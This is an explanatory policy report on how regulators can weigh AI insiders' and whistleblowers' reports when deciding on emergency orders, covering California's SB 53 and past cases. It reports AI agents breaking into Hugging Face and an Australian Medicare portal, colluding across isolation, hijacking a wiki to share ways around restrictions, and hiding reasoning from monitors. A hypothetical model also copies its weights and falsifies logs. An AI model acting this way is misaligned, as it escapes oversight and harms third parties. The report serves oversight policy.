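# Insider and whistleblower reports as evidence for emergency action against AI developers

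## What an insider report can tell a regulator

An insider report is a disclosure by a current or former worker about what happens inside an AI developer, a company that trains AI models. The worker may report to the company itself, to an authority or to the public. A whistleblower is a person who makes an insider report about danger or wrongdoing, whether or not the law protects them.

In an urgent report, a worker tells a regulator that a model is dangerous, or that the company has hidden an accident, and the regulator has to decide whether to make the company stop before anyone has proved the claim. The regulator can do this with an emergency order, which is a government order to stop or restrict the training, internal use or release of a model that takes effect before the developer has had a full hearing. A short pause is an emergency order that lasts only days, to give someone time to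 check the claim.

### Why a regulator may have only the worker's word

A developer trains and tests a model, and often uses it for the company's own research, before releasing it, if it is released at all. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Customers and academics can test a model for themselves only once it is on sale. According to the more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than any they have released.

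Regulators see little of how developers use their own models in-house. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers should tell outsiders about this use, including how long a model runs without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if the model can fool its monitors. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice both call for some reporting on internal use, but according to the paper, neither specifies what developers should disclose. Most of what outsiders know about a developer's practices is therefore what the developer chose or had to disclose, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats disclosure by employees as happening "under exceptional circumstances".

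Campaigners argue in *Call on AI companies* that employees are often the first people, and potentially the only ones, in a position to spot a dangerous development. Evidence from other industries gives this some support. According to the *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. These figures may not apply to AI, because fraud leaves invoices and bank records, while an alarming test result may leave much less evidence. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers they studied were insiders, and that at least 90% knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. They drew their cases from lists of famous whistleblowers who had succeeded, so the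 findings are good evidence that people whose reports hold up tend to know what they are talking about, but poor evidence about everyone who reports.

Insiders don't always know about an incident either. In July 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and OpenAI learned of it only a week later, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). No employee could have reported the break-in during that week, though one might have reported that the company's monitoring was too weak to detect it. The case for insider reports is stronger when a company knows about an incident and doesn't disclose it. OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), a commentary by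 Koch with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. An employee could have told a regulator about that incident during those weeks, before any outsider knew.

A regulator may also have little time to check an insider's report. Most of the wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's cases was a continuing practice, and where they could date its end, it had typically lasted about three years. An investigator who takes two months over such a case loses little. The Hugging Face attack, however, peaked within a week. Three outside investigators later spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying what the agents had done, with the company's help, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared about six weeks after the peak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this general problem the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early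 may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

On the first day, the regulator lacks corroboration, meaning evidence for a claim that does not depend on the person who first made it. A server log can corroborate a report, and so can a second worker who watched the same test, but not one who only heard about it from the first. An outsider therefore can't easily tell how much corroboration a given number of sources provides. Mills's two dozen people may have seen two dozen different things, or many of them may have sat in the same meetings and heard about the same few results.

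### Four kinds of report

How useful a report is to a regulator depends on what the worker claims. Most reports contain one or more of four kinds of claim. Each of the next four paragraphs opens with an invented example.

An insider may report a concealed incident. For example, a security engineer might report that in March a model under test copied its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to a server outside the company, and that a manager closed the file and told nobody. A regulator can probably establish whether the copying happened from network records, the closed file and the people on shift that night. Concealment is harder to establish, because the company may simply not have reported the incident yet. Even for the serious incidents that SB 53 covers, a developer normally has 15 days to tell the state, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

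A biologist who tests models for a developer might report that an unreleased model coached a novice through the steps for growing a dangerous virus. This claim of a dangerous capability is part fact and part judgment. A regulator can check whether the transcript of the test exists, and independent evaluators could run the test again. The regulator would have to infer whether the novice could have carried out the steps in a real laboratory and how likely it is that someone with bad intentions will ever get access to the model, and honest experts could read the same transcript and disagree about both.

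The third example is a report of a missing safeguard, which often also shows that a company statement is false. A worker reports that the developer promised in its published policy to automatically monitor every AI agent that edits the company's code, but that the monitor has been off for a third of those agents since June. This is probably the quickest of these claims to check, since an inspector needs only the published policy and the system's settings. The claim could well be true without there being any danger, if the unmonitored agents only did their assigned work.

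Finally, a researcher might resign and write to the regulator that the company is racing towards systems it will not be able to control. An inspector could do almost nothing with such a general warning about the company's direction. The Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026) reports a real example, in which Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told the New York City Council that companies "are being extremely reckless given the stakes". Recklessness is a judgment, and an inspector cannot use log files to confirm a forecast about models that do not exist yet. Such a warning is still evidence of what well-placed people believe, and a legislature deciding whether to write a new law may reasonably give it weight, but it is much less useful to an agency deciding whether to halt a particular model this week.

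Real reports usually mix predictions with claims about past events. One researcher's statement to Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully" is a prediction, as is other employees' fear that executives will choose profit over safety. But sources also told Mills that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or given their human monitors a "cover story". That claim is about past events, so there should be transcripts. A regulator who received the whole account would do best to set the predictions aside at first and ask which model, which test and which day.

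### Protection, investigation and an order to stop

People arguing about a whistleblower often treat three separate questions as one: whether the person deserves protection from the employer, whether the report justifies an investigation, and whether it justifies an order to stop. Answering yes to one does not imply yes to the next. The amount of evidence each needs depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would cause and who would bear it.

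Protection depends on what the worker had reason to think. SB 53, for instance, requires "reasonable cause to believe", so an evaluator who misreads a test in good faith can still be protected if the model turns out to be harmless. This low standard is practical because workers cannot question their colleagues under oath or seize records. If they needed proof before speaking, many would stay quiet until the harm had happened. When a worker is wrong, the burden on the employer is fairly small, since it only has to refrain from punishing an honest error.

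Conversely, a true report may have no legal protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that US law generally protects private-sector workers only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal. The biologist with the virus transcript might be right about the model and still be unprotected. A regulator who counted that lack of protection against the claim would be discarding good information.

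An investigation needs something more, because it takes inspectors' time and exposes trade secrets to more people. American workplace safety law offers a workable test. When a worker sends a written notice of a danger to OSHA, the federal agency that enforces the law, officials ask whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the danger exists. If there are, they must inspect as soon as practicable; if not, they must tell the workers so in writing. The inspection is meant to find out whether the danger is real, so it would be circular to demand that the worker's notice prove it. But the notice must give inspectors a place to look, and the engineer's date in March is enough for that, while the resigning researcher's letter is not.

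A mistaken order to stop does far more harm. Computers worth billions of dollars may sit idle, customers may lose a service they rely on, and a competitor with worse safety practices may take the lead. The regulator must therefore establish that the report is true, that ordinary enforcement would come too late to prevent the harm, and that stopping this model would prevent it. OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers* makes the condition about timing explicit. It lets a federal court restrain a workplace danger that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone immediately, or before the usual enforcement procedures could remove the danger. A temporary order issued without notice to the employer lasts at most five days.

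The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, follows the same pattern for AI: it would let the government act on limited evidence, but only for a short time. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. A final order, which could last 90 days and then be renewed, would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

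A short pause is a sensible but incomplete answer to the evidence dilemma. Regulators who needed near-certainty before any order couldn't use the power in the emergencies it exists for, but if any sufficiently frightening claim were enough, one mistaken or malicious worker could halt a company. A short pause avoids both problems only if investigators can answer the question before it ends. METR's six days on site, with a cooperative company and a narrow question, suggest that this is possible, though a company that fought every request could make it much harder.

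How well a report supports an emergency order also depends on the kind of claim it makes. A concealed incident supports an order best when its cause is still in place. If the March model is still running on the same network, for example, it could copy itself again tonight. For a dangerous capability, much depends on who has access to the model. The case is more urgent if the model is due for release on Friday than if only three evaluators can use it. A false statement about safeguards usually calls for a correction and perhaps a fine, and calls for a halt only if the gap it hid leaves people in danger now. A general warning probably cannot support an order by itself, however eminent the person who gives it.

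### What a government could do

Regulators have many options between ignoring a report and closing a laboratory. Few authorities hold all of the powers below, and fines are not among them, since a fine punishes a past violation without holding anything still. From mildest to most severe, a government could:

1. file the report and wait, so that officials can compare it with any later one on the same subject;
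2. ask the reporter for dates, documents and the names of others who saw the same thing;
3. send the company written questions and tell it to preserve its logs;
4. send inspectors or outside evaluators to interview staff, read transcripts and rerun tests;
5. warn other agencies, or companies whose systems the model may have reached;
6. let the work go on but require a particular safeguard, such as switching a monitor back on or cutting a model off from the internet;
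7. impose a short pause on one activity, for example a planned release or a single training run;
8. suspend the training, internal use or release of a model for weeks or months, as the FRONTIER Act would allow;
9. order the company to shut a model down altogether, an ability that developers would have to maintain under the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill described in the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

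## What California's SB 53 protects and where a report goes

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is California's law on catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law sets out what developers must publish and what they must report to the state. It also protects some of their employees from retaliation for reporting a danger, under sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. California already protected any employee who reported a breach of law, so that older protection now covers everyone on a developer's staff who reports a breach of its new duties.

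### What developers must tell the state

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. No frontier developer, large or not, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

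Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours, and must tell whichever authority suits the incident, which may be the police rather than OES. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, if death or injury results;
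- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

All but the last category require that harm has already happened. If a model copied its weights to an outside server and hurt nobody, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the company in a sufficiently dangerous way. A developer can therefore keep some alarming incidents to itself without breaking the reporting rule. The legislature added the harm requirement late in the process. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments meant to answer opponents' concerns limited some categories to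 incidents that actually cause harm.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies the law binds, because developers do not have to publish how much computing power they used. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold by late January 2026, and only OpenAI was also large. That count is probably out of date. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) calls all five "Frontier AI Companies", though this is the plaintiffs' label and not a finding about the companies' training runs. Anthropic, at least, seems to expect the law to apply to it, since its letter supporting the bill referred to rules for "frontier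 AI developers like Anthropic". An employee of a smaller company may have no way to be sure whether the law binds their employer.

### Dangers that only some employees may report

Section 1107.1 protects only "covered employees", the people whose job is to assess the risk of a critical safety incident or to deal with it. It is unclear how many people that includes, and an employee deciding whether to report has no ruling to rely on. The Labor Code's definition of these incidents includes a theft of model weights that causes only a loss of property, so LawAI thinks a court could extend the term to anyone who works on information security, and perhaps to a substantial share of a developer's staff. A court could also limit it to the safety team, or even to the few members who work on catastrophic risk.

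A covered employee may report that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. Reporting a danger that breaks no law is new ground for California's general whistleblower rules. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of three ways:

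- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

The biologist whose unreleased model coached a novice through growing a virus would have a good claim to protection, provided the information was not already publicly available in similar form. An engineer who learned that criminals could use a model to attack hospitals might have no protection, no matter how many patients were at risk, because a human would be directing the model. LawAI also objects to the threshold of 50 deaths, which is hard to calculate for a new technology and seems to leave a risk of 49 deaths unreportable. New York's whistleblower law, by comparison, covers significant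 harm to even one person.

A covered employee may report a catastrophic danger before it has hurt anyone, and needs only "reasonable cause to believe" the claim. The San Francisco Public Press, in a critical investigation of the law, concluded that it generally doesn't protect people who speak before harm occurs. That is too harsh on the section about employees, because the requirement of actual harm appears in the list of incidents that developers must report. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, told the Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would do. The statute does not require that much, though an employee without a lawyer might well fear that it does.

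Protection also depends on who receives the report. A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include OES, even though companies send their incident reports there. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. The law also does not explicitly protect someone who goes to a newspaper or posts a warning online, even when the danger is imminent.

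### Breaches of law that any employee may report

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code is California's general whistleblower law. It is much older than SB 53, which expressly leaves it in force. It protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. The report can go to a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, or any government or law enforcement agency, including OES.

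SB 53 lets any employee report new kinds of breach, which LawAI regards as the law's major success. These include failing to report a critical safety incident on time, making a false statement about catastrophic risk and failing to follow the company's own framework. Any employee of a large developer could report a monitor that had been off since June, if the framework promised to run it. The employee would not need to show that the gap could kill anyone, let alone 50 people.

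The general law, section 1102.5, does not help an employee whose only complaint is that a lawful activity is dangerous. Providing evidence is also difficult because the section does not override genuine trade secrets, as Smith (2026) notes in a guide for employees. An employee outside the safety team would therefore be wise to describe what happened and let investigators demand the technical files. Section 1107.1 has no such exception for trade secrets, so it gives covered employees somewhat stronger protection.

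### Why the protection is narrow

An earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In early September 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, made or accepted amendments that removed contractors and left only employees in safety roles protected when they report dangers. Wiener later told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details.

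Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the paper that if too many people could claim protection, more of them would use it unfairly, and developers worried about their trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes. Business groups went further and opposed any special rule for AI, arguing that existing law already covered safety reports and that researchers often disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger".

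Regulators have their own reason to like a narrow rule. As LawAI acknowledges, reports from people whose job is to assess critical safety incidents should be better informed. An official with one afternoon to decide whether to send inspectors would rather have a few reports from people who read the logs than hundreds from people who heard about them secondhand.

This argument supports some limit on who may report a danger, but it is a poor reason to exclude contractors. Developers often hire outsiders to attack their models and look for dangerous behavior, and these testers may know more about a particular model than most of the company's employees. The federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railroads all protect contractors, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The wish to protect trade secrets explains the exclusion better than concern about the quality of reports.

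### The anonymous channel inside the company

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a way to anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 to the company. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

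The internal reporting channel could produce useful evidence even when the company does nothing about a report. If an employee reports a missing safeguard in April and the directors receive that report in June, they will find it hard to say in September that nobody told them, and an investigator can ask for the dated record. But a quarterly report to directors is too slow for a danger that could cause harm within a week. Employees can go to the Attorney General without using the internal channel first.

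Using the channel also carries a risk. An employee may use it on a "good faith" belief, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe". LawAI points out that someone could report an honest but poorly founded worry, as the law allows, and then have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identified and punished them. Identifying them may be easy when only a few people could have seen a given test, and the law does not explicitly forbid the company to try. The law also does not explain what makes a channel "reasonable". A company could apparently have its own lawyers run it, though they owe their duty to the company and not to the employee.

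### Suing over retaliation

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the firing or other punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. The company's standard of proof is considerably higher than the employee's, which matters because the company holds most of the records about why it fired someone.

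The employee can also ask for a temporary court order before trial, which requires only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. An order that puts the employee back at work also helps a regulator, because the employee can then tell investigators what has changed at the company since the report.

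How much money the employee could recover is less clear. Section 1107.1 mentions attorney's fees but not damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts further litigation over remedies. A law firm's alert to employers, Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, advises that covered employees may pursue damages for any harm they suffer, and LawAI expects the same. It seems more plausible that damages are available, because SB 53 adds its remedies to those in other state laws. For example, the California Department of Industrial Relations tells workers in a notice that, under section 1102.5, an employer may have to reinstate them and pay lost wages.

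The state can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules. For the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53, that is 0.002% of yearly revenue. A large developer that hides an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million, a hundred times the maximum fine for punishing the person who revealed it. The whistleblower fine is unlikely to deter anyone, so employees' own lawsuits have to provide most of the deterrence.

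### Three people who learn of one hidden incident

Suppose a model at a large frontier developer copies its weights to an outside server during a test of coding skill, then falsifies its activity log so the company's monitor misses the copying. Nobody gets hurt, a manager closes the file, and a month later the company still hasn't told OES. The deception arguably makes this a critical safety incident, although the company's lawyers would probably deny that it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

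A safety researcher who investigates such events reads the log. The researcher is a covered employee on any sensible reading and can report both the missed deadline and the danger that the model will escape control again. If the company had in fact told OES on the tenth day without the researcher knowing, the researcher is still protected as long as the belief that it missed the deadline was reasonable, and the danger was reportable either way. The researcher would have a much weaker claim to protection after posting the log online.

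A salesperson hears the story from the researcher. Salespeople are almost certainly not covered employees, so this one can report only a breach of law, under section 1102.5. The missed deadline would qualify, but the salesperson knows of it only secondhand and would need reasonable grounds to believe both that the event met the definition and that the company had not reported it. The salesperson may have better, firsthand evidence of another breach. If the company assures customers in its slides that no model has ever evaded its monitoring, but knows otherwise, it may have made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The salesperson can report the slides to the Attorney General or OES and attach a copy.

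A tester at an outside firm, which the developer hired to evaluate the model, found the falsified log. The tester has the best evidence of the three but the least protection, because SB 53 covers the developer's employees and not its contractors' employees. The tester might argue that the developer was in effect a joint employer, a possibility Mondaq's alert raises so that companies can plan for it. LawAI thinks a court might accept that argument from a contractor who works full-time for one developer over a long period. Section 1102.5 may stop the testing firm from firing the tester for reporting a breach of law, but it would not stop the developer from dropping the firm. The firm's managers will have that risk in mind when the tester asks them for advice. A freelance tester would probably have no protection.

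### What the recipients can do

OES accepts reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public through an online portal, so the tester could at least submit one there. OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. It can pass reports on to the Governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. According to LawAI, OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior.

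Covered employees can report to the Attorney General, including through a telephone hotline. LawAI criticizes the lack of any requirement that outside channels keep a reporter's identity confidential. This is not quite right for the hotline, since Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7* requires officials to keep a caller's disclosures confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. The remaining gap comes after the initial review, when officials' questions to the company may reveal who made the report.

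Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer for SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty does not apply to them. The Attorney General's office can also investigate under its other powers. It opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, while admitting that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The complaint's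 caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Those laws are broader and allow the state to seek an injunction, but the state did not sue until about four months after the attack.

Nobody outside the government knows how often covered employees have used SB 53. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about the reports the office has reviewed. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The group didn't need an insider, because anyone could see that the documents were missing. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California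 to strengthen it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It is unclear whether legislators have acted on the request.

The state has the least power to act on the reports that SB 53 newly protects. Suppose a safety researcher brings the Attorney General strong evidence that a model could help someone kill thousands of people, and the company has met every duty in the law. LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The Attorney General could send the report to the Governor or federal officials, but they probably could not make the company stop.

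## What AI insiders have reported and what was later found

An official who receives an alarming report would want to know how earlier ones turned out. Only a handful of cases are well documented, most of them from 2026 and most about OpenAI. They are most useful when judged by what an official could have known when each report arrived.

### An engineer who thought a chatbot was sentient

In the fall of 2021, Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began testing whether LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot system, would produce discriminatory or hateful speech. After months of conversations with it, he concluded that LaMDA was sentient, or able to have feelings and experiences. He sent executives a document arguing this in April 2022, and Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post made the claim public in June.

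Lemoine could talk to LaMDA as much as he liked. His main evidence was a transcript, edited from several chats, in which LaMDA said that it was a person and feared being switched off. But LaMDA was trained on a very large amount of human writing, so it could have produced those words whether or not it felt anything. When Tiku asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine said that Tiku had treated it like a robot, so it gave her the answer she seemed to want. If so, LaMDA's claim to Lemoine that it was a person was equally weak evidence.

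Google said its ethicists and engineers had reviewed Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient and found no evidence for it and plenty against it. The company suspended him for breaking confidentiality and fired him in July. Nobody has since produced better evidence for the claim, though there is no agreed test for sentience. Google let members of the public try a version of LaMDA later that year and then built its Bard chatbot on it, and neither release led to a disaster.

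An emergency order against LaMDA would have been a mistake. It is hard to see what public danger officials could have named in it, because Lemoine was mostly worried about harm to LaMDA, not harm from it. His report did contain one true and useful observation, that the system could persuade an experienced engineer that it was a person. An official could have confirmed that from the chat logs without accepting Lemoine's explanation for it.

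### A letter that the board may never have received

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Reuters then reported, citing two people, that several researchers had written to the board before the firing about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Some staff connected the discovery with a project called Q*, which had produced a model that could solve certain math problems at the level of a grade-school student. Although the result was modest, some researchers saw it as an early sign of general reasoning ability.

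The researchers presumably had excellent access, but the public could see almost none of their evidence, because Reuters had not seen the letter and the researchers who wrote it did not reply to questions. A source told The Verge that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough. Reuters reported that OpenAI had acknowledged the project and a letter in a message to staff, but a company spokesperson said the message had only alerted staff to news stories, without commenting on their accuracy.

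Later events partly supported the researchers' view of the technology. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, and reporters traced it to Q*. Most leading developers went on to adopt something like its method. But OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk in its own tests, and no catastrophe followed. A law firm that reviewed Altman's firing for the company concluded that the board fired him because it had lost trust in him, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development.

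An official who halted Q* in November 2023 would have been right that the research mattered but wrong about how soon it might become dangerous. The official would also have been relying on two people's description of a letter written by others. It would have been sensible to ask the board for the letter first. That might have taken an afternoon, and it would at least have shown whether the board had the letter.

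### A breach that OpenAI kept from the public

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about its technology from employees' discussions. That April, executives told the staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI. Cade Metz of The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it.

OpenAI confirmed the main facts. Its executives had seen no need to announce the hack because the hacker took no customer information, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The hacker had not reached the systems where the company builds and stores its models.

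Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI after the breach, sent the board a memo warning that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. It said that his security concerns were not the reason, and it disputed his description of its security. The breach shows that an outsider could get in, but no public evidence has settled whether a foreign state had done so.

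If an employee had reported the breach in April 2023, an official would have been right to believe it and to send inspectors. Halting training would have done little good, because the hacker had got into a messaging system and the remedy was to secure it. SB 53 would probably not require OpenAI to report the same breach today, because the hacker did not reach any model weights and nobody was hurt. The state would still be most likely to learn of it from an insider.

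### The e-mails before the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees e-mailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees said that the company added no safeguards in response, according to 杨's Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them.

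The attack came from agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigators later found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also tried to hide what they had done, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the attack only after Hugging Face had announced it. Koch, who campaigns for whistleblowers, writes that the company had failed to monitor the agents' reasoning even after catching them breaking out of confinement to work together.

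This is the strongest case for taking insider reports seriously. The employees were writing about tests at their own company, and they identified a particular weakness before it contributed to a serious incident. The New York Times saw the e-mails, so the employees are unlikely to have improved their warning in hindsight. But the published accounts do not show which models or tests they had in mind, so it is unclear whether the monitoring they wanted would have caught the agents in July. The employees also do not seem to have predicted an attack on another company.

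The same article described outside researchers who had found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and others that would have exposed its code and ChatGPT users' conversations. The researchers said OpenAI disregarded them at first. Their findings support a general complaint about the company's security, but they only weakly corroborate the e-mails, because a bug that exposes conversations is little evidence of whether anyone is watching an agent under test.

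An official who received the e-mails in the spring would have had good reason to send inspectors, and to require monitoring if they found it missing. That demand would have been reasonable, since both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added monitoring after the summer's incidents, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). A regulator could have asked OpenAI to do the same before the attack. Suspending all of the company's training based on the e-mails would have been harder to defend, because they pointed to a gap in testing and not, as far as is known, to any incident.

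### The incidents that followed, and who found them

Three more incidents involving OpenAI's agents became public in September. No employee is known to have been the first to raise the alarm about any of them.

The earliest incident began in May 2026, when OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. They made more than 15,000 edits and used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When a moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents made backups. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorized activity by AI agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026).

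The researchers had to work out whose agents these were. About half had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI, but anyone can choose a name. Much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The best clue was that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards.

Insiders described OpenAI's internal response, which the researchers could not have found on a public website. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet. Four people said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation of such activity. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation of the incident. After the story appeared, it admitted that its incident reporting needed to improve, according to Euronews' *Rogue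 OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). That admission is consistent with the claim about delay but doesn't establish what the lawyers did.

An employee who went to a regulator in August would therefore have been right about the incident. An order to stop would probably have come too late for the wiki, but the regulator could have demanded records to check whether other agents were behaving the same way, and the company's files already contained at least one other case.

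On June 19, an OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but the company did not tell Australia until September 10. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes these dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

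OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the e-mail was sent. The company said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. The Australian government then made the breach public, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's response (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

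No insider report about the Medicare breach is publicly known. Someone on OpenAI's security team could have made one in mid-August, four weeks before the company told anyone in Australia. Such a report would have been easy to check, because the portal's computers could show whether someone had broken in. Officials would have needed to warn the agency urgently so that it could fix the flaw, and they could have done that without ordering OpenAI to stop anything.

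An incident involving US government websites shows why a report of "rogue" agents needs details. On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. It said the agents had taken only public information. On the same day Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also attempted a crude hack of a Department of Education website. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the attempt failed and that the department found no sign of any effect on its systems.

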